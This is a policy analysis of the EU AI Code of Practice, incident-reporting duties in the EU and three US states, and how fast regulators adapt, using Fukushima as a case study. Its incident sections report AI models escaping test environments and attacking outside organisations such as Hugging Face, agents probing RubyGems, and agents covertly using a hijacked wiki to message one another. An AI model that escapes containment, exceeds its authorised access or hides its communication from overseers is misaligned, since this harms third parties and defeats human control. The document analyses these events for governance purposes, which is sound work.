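The list no longer includes automated AI research as a separate risk, but the final definition of loss of control covers models that create or improve other AI systems. The second draft kept discrimination on the list, and the third moved it to a group of risks that developers could consider.

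The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its aim as streamlining and simplification, with a focus on clearer structure, clarifications and essential details. It had 16 safety commitments and the final Code has ten, mostly because the drafters merged them. The changes also narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation, which was a separate commitment in the third draft and covered the assessment of risk. In the final Code it is part of an appendix on testing, so outsiders test the model and its safeguards, but developers do not need outside review of their decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. A separate promise not to retaliate against staff who report dangers became one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

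Companies lobbied mainly for lighter requirements. In early 2025, Meta called the Code unworkable, and Google objected to the provisions on outside testing, which it said went beyond the AI Act. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked for lighter duties for small firms and for templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The final transparency chapter includes a standard form, and small firms may give less detail in their Model Reports, but the safety chapter has no template for risk assessment. Safety campaigners wanted compulsory outside testing. The final Code requires it but exempts developers who can't find a tester, which was a partial success for both sides.

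None of this proves that a particular letter or meeting changed a particular clause. The clearest trend across the drafts is that the Code kept covering the main dangers but gave outsiders a smaller role. The final text still requires developers to assess loss of control, as the first draft did, but the public will see less of the assessment.

Much of what the Code requires was not new. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) places the Code in a line of such voluntary commitments. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures one by one with what leading AI companies were already doing or had publicly promised to do. The Code may mainly make such practices harder to abandon for developers that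 already have them, while other developers may have to start new work. The *International AI Safety Report* found that existing frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk, whereas the Code's signatories have to assess all four.

### Whether catastrophic risks displaced rights

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act complained that the code's third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They thought the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed on. In this case, attention to rare catastrophes appears to crowd out attention to common harms, rather than the reverse.

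*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as violations of rights. Harms to rights may be more likely to occur now and may affect many vulnerable people, but covering them would have made companies' costs harder to predict. If this influenced the drafters, the wish for predictability helped keep catastrophic risks at the top of the list, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the crowding-out claim.

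The final text partly addressed the legislators' concerns. When developers look for further systemic risks, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. They still decide whether any of these qualifies, partly by asking whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination often fails that test, because a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too. Of the four compulsory risks, only harmful manipulation mentions fundamental rights, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes even that as very limited.

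So the legislators were right that the legal priority had shifted, but showing that companies did less about discrimination as a result would require evidence that developers moved staff or tests away from bias after July 2025. Public benchmarks already concentrated on bias, so the shift may have corrected an imbalance. Data protection law and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also cover some harms to rights, whereas few other laws require anyone to check whether a model could escape its owner's control. But until the postponed high-risk rules apply, people harmed by a biased hiring system have less protection than the legislators had planned.

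### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including those five and Anthropic. Many of the others make smaller models, which the safety chapter does not cover.

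Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It dismissed the rest of the Code, which sets ordinary commercial duties on transparency and copyright, as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it restricts innovation. No Chinese developer has signed, although several make very capable models that anyone can download.

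Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. Signing was meant to be easier. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny would be a mistake if companies signed and then did little, because supervisors would be focusing on other companies.

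Signing the Code gives a company limited legal protection, and two papers disagree about how much. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* says that signatories that follow the Code are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues instead that the Act reserves this presumption for official technical standards, and that developers can use the Code only to demonstrate compliance. On that reading, the AI Office can accept that a developer followed every step of the Code and still find that it broke the Act.

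### Evidence of compliance in 2026

Companies' own accounts are weak evidence of whether they comply. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a company has an obvious interest in describing itself favourably just before enforcement begins.

Shortly before then, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) independently scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found low scores, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More worryingly, the commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Under the Code, developers define acceptable risk in their frameworks, so a vague framework makes the duty not to proceed almost impossible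 to enforce. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, and that no standard audit exists.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Mätzler says supervisors had been very cooperative until then. The office also sent requests about copyright, which Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described as an "avalanche". Copyright clearly takes up some of the office's time, but there is no sign that it delayed work on safety,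 since the office asked about both in the same week.

The Code's hardest test so far came from incidents at two signatories. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Code's list of security measures includes isolating models in sealed environments. The public evidence does not show whether the companies isolated their models less well than the Code requires, or did roughly what it requires and the requirement was too weak.

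Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions have covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed afterwards, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are about dangerous behaviour, which suggests that the regulator does not relax once the paperwork is complete. But the office began asking them after break-ins that had made headlines around the world, so they do not show that it would have found the danger from the companies' reports.

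The AI Office may also lack the legal power to act on what it learns. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it exempts research. Under the Code, developers are to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

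Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. Refusing the institute access does not by itself breach the Code, which lets a developer choose any qualified independent evaluator. But it shows how easily a company can end purely voluntary testing, and so why the Code's duty on outside evaluation could make a difference.

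That duty is hard to enforce while nobody has settled who counts as a qualified evaluator. The AI Office discussed a scoring system for evaluators' skills and independence with 19 organisations in July 2026. In October, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* still presented the office's views as subject to change. Until the system is ready, a developer can more easily claim that it found no suitable evaluator, or pick a friendly one. A clear standard would give developers less discretion over who counts as qualified.

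Three civil-society groups, including The Future Society, warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them in the letter, which Uuk summarises. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results itself. They did not ask for less paperwork, which suggests that these safety advocates see weak verification as the bigger problem.

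*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission in October 2026, examines the Code's commitment on who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. This commitment bears most directly on crowding out. The Code separates four jobs: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. Under the Code's recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. The study interprets these duties, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns them into recommendations for developers, but it doesn't audit what developers have done.

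The study focuses on how companies allocate responsibility, and gives a detailed checklist for it, because that part of the Code most needs clarifying. It gives less space to the next measure, which requires management to oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chart of responsibilities is easier to inspect than the number of people looking for dangerous failures. The AI Office could use the measure on resources to test directly for crowding out. It could ask each signatory how many staff and how much computing power it gave to each of the four risks, to unnamed dangers and to compliance documents, in the year before it signed and each year since.

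## Which AI incidents the reporting rules cover

Safety documents can describe only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Regulators are supposed to learn about the others from incident reports, preferably while the damage is still small. The break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July 2026, tested whether such reporting works. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal cybersecurity test.

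According to DW, OpenAI said the incident involved two models, the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. The OECD incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records no theft of customer data. The case is hard to fit into any reporting rule because a developer lost control of its models for a time, which is one of the dangers the AI Act names, but there were no injuries, the known damage was modest, and one of the models was not on sale.

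### The four harms in the AI Act

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

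- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach fits none of these well. Nobody died or fell ill. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, but that probably doesn't make it critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests the disruption was irreversible. A theft of users' personal data might have counted as the third harm through data protection law, but there was no such theft. The fourth harm is the most plausible, since cleaning up after a break-in costs money, but the Act doesn't say how much harm to property is serious. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, and that companies have criticised this because it makes reporting procedures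 hard to build.

Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems whose faults usually become apparent when they harm someone, as with a program that sorts hospital patients. A general-purpose model can prove dangerous well before it harms anyone. If a developer discovered that its model had copied itself to a third party's server and done nothing else, none of the four harms would have occurred.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* uses the same definition in a separate duty for makers of high-risk systems, who report to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first aim of that duty, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns early. This makes sense for frequent harms, because early reports about a faulty hiring program can prevent later cases. With a rare catastrophe, the first report might be about the catastrophe itself.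 The draft also leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out, so it gives developers of those models little help in deciding which incidents are serious.

### What the Code adds

The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for each kind of harm and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. These deadlines are counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

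| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. Developers must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models, and give outsiders a way to report such incidents to them.

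The engineers who understand an escaped model are the best people both to stop it and to explain what happened. The Code allows a short first report, so they can leave most of the explaining until later and reporting takes less time away from stopping the model.

A break-in at another company fits the Code's cybersecurity category much better than any of the Act's four harms, but the Code applies only to signatories such as OpenAI. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists Meta's models among those involved in recent hacking incidents. Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it could argue that it need not report a break-in that did no serious harm. Even if an incident clearly qualified under the Act, Meta would have to meet only the Act's deadline, which is vaguer than the Code's.

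### Whether an unreleased model counts

The duty to report applies to developers that have placed a model on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a free model also counts as placed on the market if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

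Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the Act exempts research and testing before release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, and that its developer had a duty to report serious incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) agree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

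A similar incident could escape the rule. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was one it had never released. If it had run the test with that model alone, Hugging Face could have suffered the same attack, but the argument based on Sol would no longer apply. A developer's duty to report an incident may therefore depend on which models it happened to test together, which has little to do with how dangerous the incident was.

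The Commission has some ways to close this gap without a new law. Its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, from the start of that run onwards. An unreleased model might therefore count as already on the market if it came from the same run as a released one. This reading would not cover a model from a new run, and outsiders often can't tell whether a model came from a new run or an earlier one.

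The Commission has also said that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it will judge each case separately, according to MLex (2026). The Act's recitals give this view some support, because they exempt a developer's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but nobody has settled whether a test counts as real-world if the model accidentally escapes from it.

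Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models. Companies usually cite legal certainty to argue for lighter rules, but Lagodinsky cites it to ask for clearer coverage of a dangerous event. A rule could be predictable and still cover escapes if it plainly required developers to report them.

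Tying duties to release is practical because the release date is easy to check and researchers who never sell anything can experiment freely. But as Küsters observes, developers run their most demanding capability tests before release, so the duty to report starts after some of the riskiest work. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover both test flights and certified aircraft. He suggests that the Commission set out how to report incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code, new guidance or a dedicated channel.

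The market-placement condition would do harm beyond leaving a danger uncovered if developers moved risky work to before release, or kept dangerous models internal for longer, to avoid reporting. There is no sign of either in the known incidents.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had reported a week earlier that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident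 and was in contact with the company.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI's silence over RubyGems may have more to do with the rule than with its willingness to follow it, because the law may not have required a report. If OpenAI is right, there was no attack to report. Even if the researchers are right that there was an attempt, a failed attempt is not one of the Act's four harms, nor is it clearly a serious breach under the Code.

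A third case is even further from the definition. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so the Code sets no obvious deadline. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, said on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it.

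Outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. A wider definition of a reportable incident would not have helped if OpenAI had failed to notice what its agents were doing. But OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything in public. A duty to report harmless misbehaviour might have led to an earlier warning.

Public pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct more than the legal definition did. In September, PYMNTS reported OpenAI's complaint that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour. On 16 September the company disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. By then the Commission had publicly warned developers to take reporting seriously, so the law may have contributed to the pressure.

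The AI Office can also ask questions when nobody has filed a report. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August, and it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins. Constantin reports that its security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. A company that supplies incomplete information risks a fine. The office can therefore get details of an incident that a developer didn't have to report, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

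### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary that LawAI published, apply the three laws to the Hugging Face breach. All three define the term identically, with four categories:

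1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

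The first three categories require more actual harm than the Hugging Face breach caused. Only the fourth could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all its conditions. The models had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but this may not count as deception if they did not try to hide it. The breach arguably happened outside a test of that behaviour, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, since the incident caused limited financial damage and no physical injury.

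The argument that the breach met the last condition is stronger than the small damage suggests. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But the law also requires a risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and stealing the answers to a test falls far short of that. A developer could therefore make a reasonable legal case either for reporting the breach or for not reporting it.

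The fourth category is narrower than it looks because an incident must meet all three conditions. Suppose a company's lawyers think each condition has an independent 60% chance of being met. The chance that all three are met is then about 22%, so the lawyers could reasonably advise against reporting even though they think each condition is more likely than not to be met. The company may also need a long investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive, which is the sort of information officials wanted the report to provide.

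Reports under the $1 billion threshold can still be useful, although Arnold and Llerena say that officials would learn nothing new from a law covering only massive damage or loss of life. Officials would know about an attack that killed 50 people, but they might not know that the attackers had used an AI model, and the developer's records could be the only evidence. Such a report would come too late for the first victims, but it would help officials investigate the attack and perhaps prevent another.

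Unlike the EU rules, the state laws apply whether or not a model has been released, so they cover models that a developer is still training or uses only inside the company. The next table shows how both sets of rules apply to the Hugging Face breach and four invented variations.

| Event | EU rules, for a company that has signed the Code | The three US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, one of them released, break into another company | Probably reportable | Doubtful |
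| An unreleased model does the same on its own | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Agents try to break into an outside website but fail | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Thieves copy a released model, and there are no injuries | Reportable | Not reportable |
| An unreleased model escapes control and someone is injured | Disputed | Reportable |

A developer operating in both places would have to report more of these events than either set of rules requires on its own. None of the rules clearly covers the failed break-in, although that event might give the earliest warning.

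The states also require little more in a report than the date and a short description. Companies have 15 days to report in California, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York. A short report takes few engineers away from other work, so these laws are unlikely to displace much safety research. But the state would not learn how hard it was for the models to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether there were earlier signs.

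### Clear triggers and near misses

A narrow definition is easier to apply and produces fewer reports. A company can train its staff to recognise an injury or a stolen model, but "a worrying result" could describe much of what a safety team finds. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, and it reported attacks on three outside organisations. If a rule on near misses had made Anthropic report 1% of those runs separately, the AI Office would have received about 1,410 reports. If each took four hours to review, they would have occupied its enforcement unit, which The Next Web puts at 36 people, for about a month. The unit could easily have missed the few serious ones.

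Broad reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every alarming test result leads to an official report, a developer may run fewer tests that could produce such results. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that require a company to report on internal models only if it carries out a risk assessment, because the company can avoid reporting by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. They would set minimum requirements for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they are not punished for finding problems.

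The argument for reporting near misses is that catastrophes are too rare to show whether the risk is changing. Suppose models escape from their developers' control five times a year, and each escape has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a catastrophe. Officials would receive about one report a century if the rules covered only catastrophes, but five a year if they covered escapes. With five a year, officials might be able to tell within several years whether the number was falling.

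Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as the disaster. At Texas City, BP had plenty of data on slips and falls, but it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A count of rude or false chatbot answers would probably be just as poor a guide to whether a model can escape. Reports of actual escapes would be much better, even when no harm followed.

Arnold and Llerena propose choosing reportable events by how much they would change officials' understanding of the risk. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if no harm resulted. An agency with limited power to write detailed rules could stop requiring reports of some kinds of event once they were well understood. Developers would still have to write longer,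 more costly reports in only a narrow set of cases.

"Unexpected" is a vague trigger, because a company can always say that it expected something similar. A rule could be broad but more precise if it required a report whenever a model gains access to an outside computer that neither its developer nor the computer's owner has authorised it to use. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, whether or not the model was on the market. Engineers could check access records for such a breach more easily than they could decide whether a model had meant to deceive them. The developer would still have to notice the access, but it would have less room to dispute whether the rule applied.

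The timing of reports could matter as much as their content. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that periodic reports save time and avoid the incentive to rush safety assessments before a launch. This form of crowding out is plausible, because a duty tied to release can concentrate a safety team's work in the weeks before a launch, even though the company may have been using the model internally for months. For most incidents, Arnold and Llerena would accept slower reports, with a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They would keep rapid reporting for the most severe cases.

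Some dangerous events arise from how several AI systems interact, rather than from a single incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one harmful event. Its example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and pushed up prices without any explicit agreement. The wiki incident would be just as hard to report under that assumption, because many agents finding a way to communicate deserved attention, but none of the 18,000 posts was a serious incident by itself.

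Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report an incident. Outsiders uncovered both the wiki and RubyGems cases, which supports this objection. The Code requires developers to accept reports from outsiders, but those reports go to the company, which may have reasons to keep them quiet. California's law provides for a channel through which the public can report critical safety incidents directly to the state.

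Even a good report on a near miss can't prevent an accident if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The Kemeny Commission found that more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to send operators new instructions, but the company sent none.

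AI reports could be held up in the same way. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of AI models, because the federal government would normally lead the response to a national security threat. The AI Act is more flexible and allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU once they have agreed on how to protect it.

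## How quickly rules and supervisors can respond to new dangers

The engineer's warning about Davis-Besse never left the company. Even a warning that reaches the authorities may have no effect if they need years to change a rule or have nobody free to act on it.

A rule that stays the same helps companies plan. A developer that knows how it must test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons can hire the right specialists, build the equipment once and compare each new model with the last. But the test was designed for the models of its year. If it measures how much a chatbot's advice helps a novice in a laboratory, it will miss much of the danger from a later model that can order materials and supervise the work itself. Developers could keep passing the test even as it captured less of the danger each year.

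### Two years between reviews

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, partly to make it more predictable for developers. METR's tests give an idea of how far the technology can move in that time. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The number of doublings between reviews is then:

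24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7

That is roughly a hundredfold increase. If the best models could finish one-hour tasks at one review, the best models at the next would be able to finish tasks of about 100 hours.

| Time between reviews | Doublings at METR's pace | Growth in time horizon | Growth at half that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 10 times |

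The slower pace may be closer to what happens in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real horizons started lower but grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

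Progress is also uneven across tasks, and AI models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can often check whether hacking worked, since an attack either gets in or fails, so the parts of a rule that deal with hacking may go out of date especially fast.

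The danger a model poses doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to its horizon. A model with a hundred times the horizon might have no new dangerous ability, or it might be the first that can run a major attack from start to finish. If such an ability appeared at a random moment, the next two-yearly review would be a year away on average. Somebody would then have to write the new text, and the first Code took nine months to write.

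### What TEPCO and its regulator knew

Authorities can also be slow to act on a danger they already know about. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators and wrecked the seawater cooling pumps. Three reactor cores were soon badly damaged, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

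An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that since 2006 both the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012). They also knew that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores.

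That estimate came from a method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power companies had been improperly involved in choosing the method, and NISA adopted it without checking whether it was sound. NISA published nothing about its own evaluations of the tsunami risk and kept no records of them, so no outsider could object. TEPCO justified waiting by using a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, and by arguing that probability methods were too uncertain to rely on.

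Japan did revise its earthquake guidelines in 2006, and NISA told power companies to check their existing reactors against them. TEPCO's interim reports covered the reactor buildings and only a few of the other important safety systems. The full check was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone it to January 2016. TEPCO already knew that the reactors needed many reinforcements, but it had added none to Units 1 to 3 when the earthquake came. NISA knew that the work was late and did not insist on it.

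According to the National Diet of Japan's inquiry, TEPCO resisted mainly because new requirements could interrupt the operation of old reactors, and because admitting that the reactors needed improvement could weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA had similar fears because it had assured the public that the plants were safe, and it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO held meetings about risk, but its list of dangers included losing public trust and running the reactors less often, and never a severe accident. The inquiry called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation had come to serve the companies more than the public.

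Of the cases in banking and industry, this one best fits the claim that protecting incumbents' stability makes a catastrophe more likely. The company and the regulator both put off safety work because they wanted the reactors to keep running. But the harm occurred because nobody enforced a requirement, not because complying with one used up engineers' time.

### Other explanations of the delay

TEPCO gives a more innocent explanation. It had publicly announced that its final report would cover tsunamis, and then a 2007 earthquake near Niigata gave it more to check. If those checks caused the delay, the response to one earthquake delayed protection against the next tsunami, which would be a case of crowding out. But the checks hardly explain a postponement of six and a half years, and the inquiry found that TEPCO carried out no significant seismic assessments after its interim reports.

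Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, blamed Japanese culture. In the preface he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and listed obedience, insularity and a reluctance to question authority among its causes. That is hard to reconcile with the safe shutdown of the reactors at the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake's centre. Another Japanese company had built that plant almost 15 metres above sea level, under the same national regulator.

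Japan's Supreme Court raised a more serious difficulty in 2022, when it ruled that the state was not liable for the accident. The tsunami was much larger than experts had forecast, so a sea wall designed for the forecast would probably not have stopped it. On this view, TEPCO would have built an inadequate defence even if it had promptly done what it was told. The inquiry also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in Unit 1 before the water arrived, which no sea wall could have prevented.

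But some precautions work without an accurate forecast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators told nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site, whatever the cause. NISA did not pass these measures on to TEPCO, and the inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident. At Fukushima, one emergency generator at Unit 6 was cooled by air instead of seawater. It kept working, and Units 5 and 6 shut down safely.

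Faster reviews would have done little good at Fukushima, because TEPCO could choose its own deadline for meeting the guidelines. The revised guidelines were already almost five years old when the tsunami struck.

### What the Code's drafters asked for

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter worried about both the rules and the people enforcing them. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they suggested that reviews every two years could be lighter than the original nine-month drafting process. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology changed. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare and exceptional cases.

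They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations was becoming outdated. They had written the chapter for a handful of developers at the frontier, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, consider measures of capability as well as computing power, and give developers a quick way to argue that a model didn't belong in the category. A threshold that nobody updates can cover too many models, leaving supervisors less time for each. It can also miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but somebody has to notice them first.

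The drafters praised the AI Office's staff but said that the office had few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They proposed a separate foresight unit of people with strong technical records.

This is the most direct evidence of crowding out at an AI regulator. It comes from people who had worked with the office for nine months, but it is their impression, not a count of hours. Some of the deadlines presumably came from the Code, which was largely about catastrophic risk, so work on known catastrophic risks may have been displacing the search for unknown ones.

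### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

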